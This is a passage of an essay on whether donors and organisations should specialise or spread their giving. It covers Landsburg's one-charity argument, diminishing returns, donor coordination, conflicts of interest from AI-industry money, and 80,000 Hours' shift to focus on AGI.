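Neglecting the welfare of AI systems could be a permanent mistake. Nobody has established whether any AI system has experiences, so nobody can say whether a disaster is happening now or how large it is. But *Beyond Existential Risk* lists the legal rights of digital beings among the decisions that societies might lock in after developing human-level AI. If such beings can suffer and the first laws treat them as property, a surviving civilisation could repeat slavery with far more victims and no prospect of abolition.

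The article's remedies resemble those of Williams. It suggests international treaties on digital rights that lapse unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, wider sharing of power over advanced AI, and more moral debate before irreversible decisions. The 2019 blog post's objection to Williams applies here too, because a rule that keeps every question open also keeps open those that people have answered correctly. For example, most people would welcome locking in a permanent ban on slavery.

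These arguments give longtermists good reason to divide their own money between preventing extinction and keeping it possible to correct mistakes later. They may even support some spending on animals, if attitudes to animals now will shape how future societies treat other kinds of minds. They give much less support to malaria nets. A longtermist who accepts all of them could still end foreign aid, so the case for continuing it has to rest on what a society owes to people who will otherwise die this year.

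## Should one donor or organisation specialise even if society should not?

Each donor, foundation or government controls only part of a society's giving, so someone who wants society to fund a dozen causes still has to decide whether to fund a dozen herself.

### Landsburg's second hundred dollars

In his Slate column *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued that a small donor should give to only one charity. Someone who gives $100 to CARE, which fights poverty, has judged that CARE will use it better than the American Cancer Society would. If she gives her next $100 to the cancer society, she must think her first gift changed that comparison, but $100 has no noticeable effect on a problem as large as hunger. Uncertainty about which charity is better doesn't justify splitting her gifts either, because if CARE was her best guess for the first $100, it is still her best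 guess for the second.

Landsburg imagines a donor who plans to give to CARE and then to a cancer charity. He bets that if she heard somebody else was giving $100 to CARE today, she wouldn't skip her own gift to CARE and move straight on to the cancer charity. Yet the other donor's $100 does as much for hungry people as hers, so if that gift doesn't change her priorities, her own shouldn't either. Landsburg suspects that people who give to ten charities enjoy being able to say so.

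*The one charity theorem* gives a short proof. If each charity's results change smoothly with its funding, the good done by a small sum is approximately

m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + mₙxₙ,

where x is the amount each charity receives and m is its marginal value. The total is largest when all the money goes to the charity with the highest m. Splitting is equally good only if two charities have exactly the same marginal value, which is very unlikely.

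Whether a donor should give everything to one field depends on how large her gift is relative to the field's spending and on how good her second choice is. Coefficient Giving expects to spend $1.15 billion on AI and biosecurity in 2026. If a field spends that much a year and has logarithmic returns, a $10,000 gift lowers its marginal value by less than 0.001%, so the donor should split her gift only if her second choice is within 0.001% of her first. A $1 billion gift would lower the marginal value by almost half, so a funder giving that much should switch to its second choice partway through if that choice is more than about half as good as the first.

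The rule can fail for small donors too. A $10,000 gift is tiny beside the whole field of AI safety, but it may be all that one researcher's project needs. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports longtermist projects, had a median grant of about $8,200 in late 2022. A donor who fills one project's budget should look for another, though usually in the same field. The rule also assumes that she can rank the charities, so Landsburg's argument doesn't apply if she thinks that helping hens and helping people can't be compared.

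### How far one gift moves the total

Chappell wants society to diversify, but he thinks a donor may serve that aim best by giving only to the most neglected part of her ideal portfolio, such as shrimp welfare.

American charity and foreign aid total $791 billion. In this example, a cause should ideally get 1% of that but gets 0.001%. A donor with $10,000 and a funder with $1 billion each give everything to the cause for a year. The last column assumes that returns are logarithmic and that, at the ideal share, the next dollar does as much good in this cause as elsewhere.

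| | Yearly spending on the cause | Share of the total | Good done by the next dollar, compared with elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $7.91 million | 0.001% | 1,000 times |
| After the donor's $10,000 | $7.92 million | 0.001001% | 999 times |
| After the funder's $1 billion | $1.008 billion | 0.127% | 7.8 times |
| Ideal | $7.91 billion | 1% | the same |

The donor closes about 1/790,000 of the gap and the funder closes an eighth of it, so neither has a reason to give to causes that already have their ideal share. If the donor had copied society's ideal portfolio, she would have given the neglected cause only $100. That would be the right policy if everyone else followed it too.

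The funder should split its money if other causes are also badly neglected. Suppose a second cause should also get 1% but now gets 0.01%, or $79 million. The next dollar does ten times as much good in the first cause, so the donor should still give everything to that cause. The funder should raise the first cause's funding to $79 million and then divide the rest equally, giving about $536 million to the first and $464 million to the second.

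Spreading the money over time may matter even more. If the $1 billion is all the funder has, spending it in one year multiplies the first cause's budget by 127, while spending $100 million a year for ten years multiplies it by almost 14 each year. On the logarithmic curve, the slower plan does more than five times as much good, provided the opportunities don't disappear in the meantime.

If the percentages were shares of world output instead, the cause would already be getting about $1.2 billion a year. Even the funder's $1 billion would raise the cause's share only to about 0.0018%, and the next dollar would still do about 540 times as much good there as elsewhere.

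### Have large funders reached falling returns?

Readers of Chappell's essay argued in 2026 about whether real funders are in that position. One said that maximising expected choiceworthiness already leads to diversification because returns diminish. Another replied that almost every decision-maker in effective altruism is still in the range where returns do not noticeably fall. The first asked why funds that care about impact, such as the Animal Welfare Fund, make so many different grants within one cause. The second answered that donors spread their money more than the theory implies they should, which doesn't make the theory wrong. He thought diversification was good but needed some justification other than falling returns. He conceded that animal welfare was probably the cause where returns were most likely to fall noticeably, at least for a donor with about a billion dollars.

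Whether a donor should specialise depends on how good the next project is, not on how many grants it already makes. A fund might support forty small projects because each needs only $50,000, and still have another forty equally good ones waiting. GiveWell has lowered its threshold for grants, which is direct evidence that its returns are falling as it approaches $1 billion a year.

The evidence for AI safety points the other way but is weaker. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team granted $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, while tripling its staff. Julian Hazell, who works there, said the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, a shortage of people to find good projects had been holding the field back, and more money alone would have achieved less. But the team was judging its own grants, years before anyone could know their results.

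Coefficient Giving divides its own money among worldviews, but it says that smaller donors, or those more confident in one worldview, can sensibly focus on a single area. Some donors find this inconsistent and ask why moral uncertainty would be a good reason for a foundation to spread its money but not for everyone else to do the same.

Whether one donor or organisation should specialise depends on the reason for spreading. Falling returns and the value of keeping experienced staff in several fields apply only to a large funder. Snowden likewise thinks the most persuasive reasons for supporting several charities apply more to large grant-making institutions than to typical individual donors. Moral uncertainty applies to everyone, but a small donor who cares about the whole portfolio can respond to it by giving to the causes society most neglects among those supported by worldviews she finds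 credible. A donor who wants her own giving to be balanced will still want to split it, and the foundation's advice gives her no reason to change that preference.

### Donors who react to one another

In Slate Star Codex's *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), the blogger Ozy argued that most people should give to one charity, but that the best one differs from person to person, so a society of effective altruists would still fund scientific research. Scott Alexander thought this confused the wish to avoid disaster with the fact that a cause's easiest gains come first. He argued that people who separate the two don't need to diversify in quite the way Ozy thought.

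Giving What We Can describes how donations can spread across charities without anyone intending it, because the easy gains at each charity run out. Donors fill the best charity's budget, the next donors fill the second best's, and so on, so society funds many charities even though each donor gives to only one.

This works only if donors can see what others have given. Suppose 1,000 people each give $10,000 in the last week of December, and the best charity can use only $4 million. If they all follow a recommendation to give there, it gets $10 million. Kaufman's *Diversity In Giving* considers several remedies. Each donor could split their gift among charities, but the charities would then spend more on processing donations. Donors could choose partly at random. If each gave to the best charity with 40% probability, it would usually receive within about $300,000 of the $4 million. Or they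 could give to an organisation such as GiveWell, which passes the money to the best charity that still has room for it.

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a pooled fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. It argues that nobody is entitled to enough confidence to back a single cause. Pooling can also change where the money should go, because the best use of $100,000 may not be the best use of $500,000. A donor to the pool still gives to one place, and the pool's managers spread the money across causes.

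A donor's attempt to specialise can fail because large funders adjust their grants in response to hers. Suppose a foundation intends to bring a malaria charity's budget up to $50 million. If she gives the charity $10,000, the foundation can give $10,000 less and will spend that money on something else, so her gift in effect adds $10,000 to the foundation's general budget. If the foundation instead refuses to provide more than half of any charity's income, her $10,000 allows it to give the charity another $10,000.

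A specialist has the most influence over work that large funders can't or won't support. Good Ventures, for example, is a private foundation, so it can't fund political campaigns. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants in the field.

The more money specialists have, the more they need to know about each other's giving. Filling the gap in the worked example would take about 790,000 donors giving $10,000 a year, so none of them needs to worry about overshooting. Eight funders giving $1 billion a year would fill it, and a ninth that didn't know about them would waste much of its money.

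### Money that is about to arrive

Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025) that donors who share the outlook of many Anthropic employees should give sooner, before those employees have money to give. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and you have $200,000. If you split it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If you give it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. The second $100,000 adds 9% to this year's budget but would add only 1% to next year's, so it is probably worth much more now.

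Early money can also help charities prepare to use more. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can use well at a given time, and it grows slowly because people have to find projects and hire staff. If the $7.91 million cause spends $150,000 per worker, it employs about 50 people. Spending $1 billion at that rate would require about 6,700. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious evaluation of AI safety grants. According to Pollard, GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by phone, spent part of 2026 building a supply chain to provide many more phones, at about $15 each.

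Kaufman admitted that Anthropic might fail, that its shares might take years to list, or that its employees might want to fund other things. When he wrote, forecasters expected the company to list around June 2027, and people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. It listed in November 2026 at five times that. Most employees can't give much before the spring, so donors who missed his advice still have a few months to follow it. The advice applies only to causes the new donors are likely to support. A donor who funds campaigns to halt AI development has no reason to hurry, because few Anthropic employees are likely to fund them in her place.

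Charities can also prepare too eagerly for new money. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund greatly increased the money available for AI safety, and people left their jobs to start new organisations. Months later the fund collapsed, leaving more people competing for the old amount of money. Anthropic is a different kind of company, but Canelakes points out that the value of its promised giving depends on its share price.

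### Donors with a stake in the answer

That dependence on the share price creates a conflict of interest. If new laws slowed AI development and Anthropic's shares halved, the founders' $112 billion pledge would shrink to $56 billion. Even a founder who kept nothing for himself would have a reason to prefer safety work that leaves the company free to grow. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies.

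The influence need not involve pressure. Charities may avoid criticising a company whose staff they hope will fund them, and grantmakers may pass over campaigns for an AI pause that their clients would dislike. Members of the movement have proposed that organisations disclose how much of their income comes from people with a large financial interest in AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. This removes the motive of private gain, but the value of the nonprofit's shares still depends on Anthropic's success.

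These conflicts strengthen the case for independent specialists. If money from AI companies flows mainly to technical research, a donor with no such ties can do more by funding regulation or public campaigns, if she thinks they are worth funding. When most of the money for a cause comes from people with the same interest, society's portfolio is less diverse than its list of grants makes it look.

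### An organisation that specialised

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, explains in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) why it decided to concentrate on one problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it had also researched careers in many other fields. By 2025 it thought that AGI might arrive within a few years, that laws and norms could still be influenced, and that it did not have enough staff to cover AI well along with everything else.

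It kept its old articles online but said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. It acknowledged that this would leave those areas more neglected, pointed to other advisers such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, and said it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

A commenter called Rocky argued, in reply to the 80,000 Hours announcement, that newer groups could not quickly replace an adviser with thirteen years of refinement and public trust, and wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under a separate name. Another critic of 80,000 Hours, who worked on AI full-time and mostly accepted strong longtermism, thought central organisations should not commit entirely to one cause when there is so much uncertainty about which is best. He added that about 30% of effective altruists in a survey would not have joined the movement if it hadn't focused on their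 top cause.

Chana Messinger, a new member of staff, answered that she wanted organisations to act on what they believe. She conceded that the change could be a mistake if it drove away part of the audience or damaged the wider community, or if AI turned out to be less dangerous. Another member of staff said they had considered a separate website and might still build one.

Rocky's objection shows why Landsburg's rule is a poor guide here. A donor who stops giving $100 to cancer research leaves that field almost unchanged. But 80,000 Hours, though tiny compared with society, was one of the main sources of career advice for people who wanted to work on pandemics, nuclear weapons or factory farming. An organisation can specialise safely only if it is small in both the fields it leaves and the one it joins, or if somebody else takes over its old work.

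Specialising can also bring diminishing returns quickly. AIM, a charity incubator, explains in *Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization* that founders, ideas and funding are scarce within any single cause. It expects that if it launched ten animal charities a year, instead of ten across several causes, the weakest two would do far less good than the best two, and only a small minority would find long-term funding.

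One reader suggested that 80,000 Hours should commit in advance to returning to its broader work if AI investment fell below a set amount, or if models failed a chosen test by 2030. The organisation said only that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. Until January 2026, its announcement gave "by 2030" as the plausible date for AGI. The organisation has kept the same strategy but changed the date to "within the next decade", because its staff think 2030 to 2035 is likelier than any earlier date.
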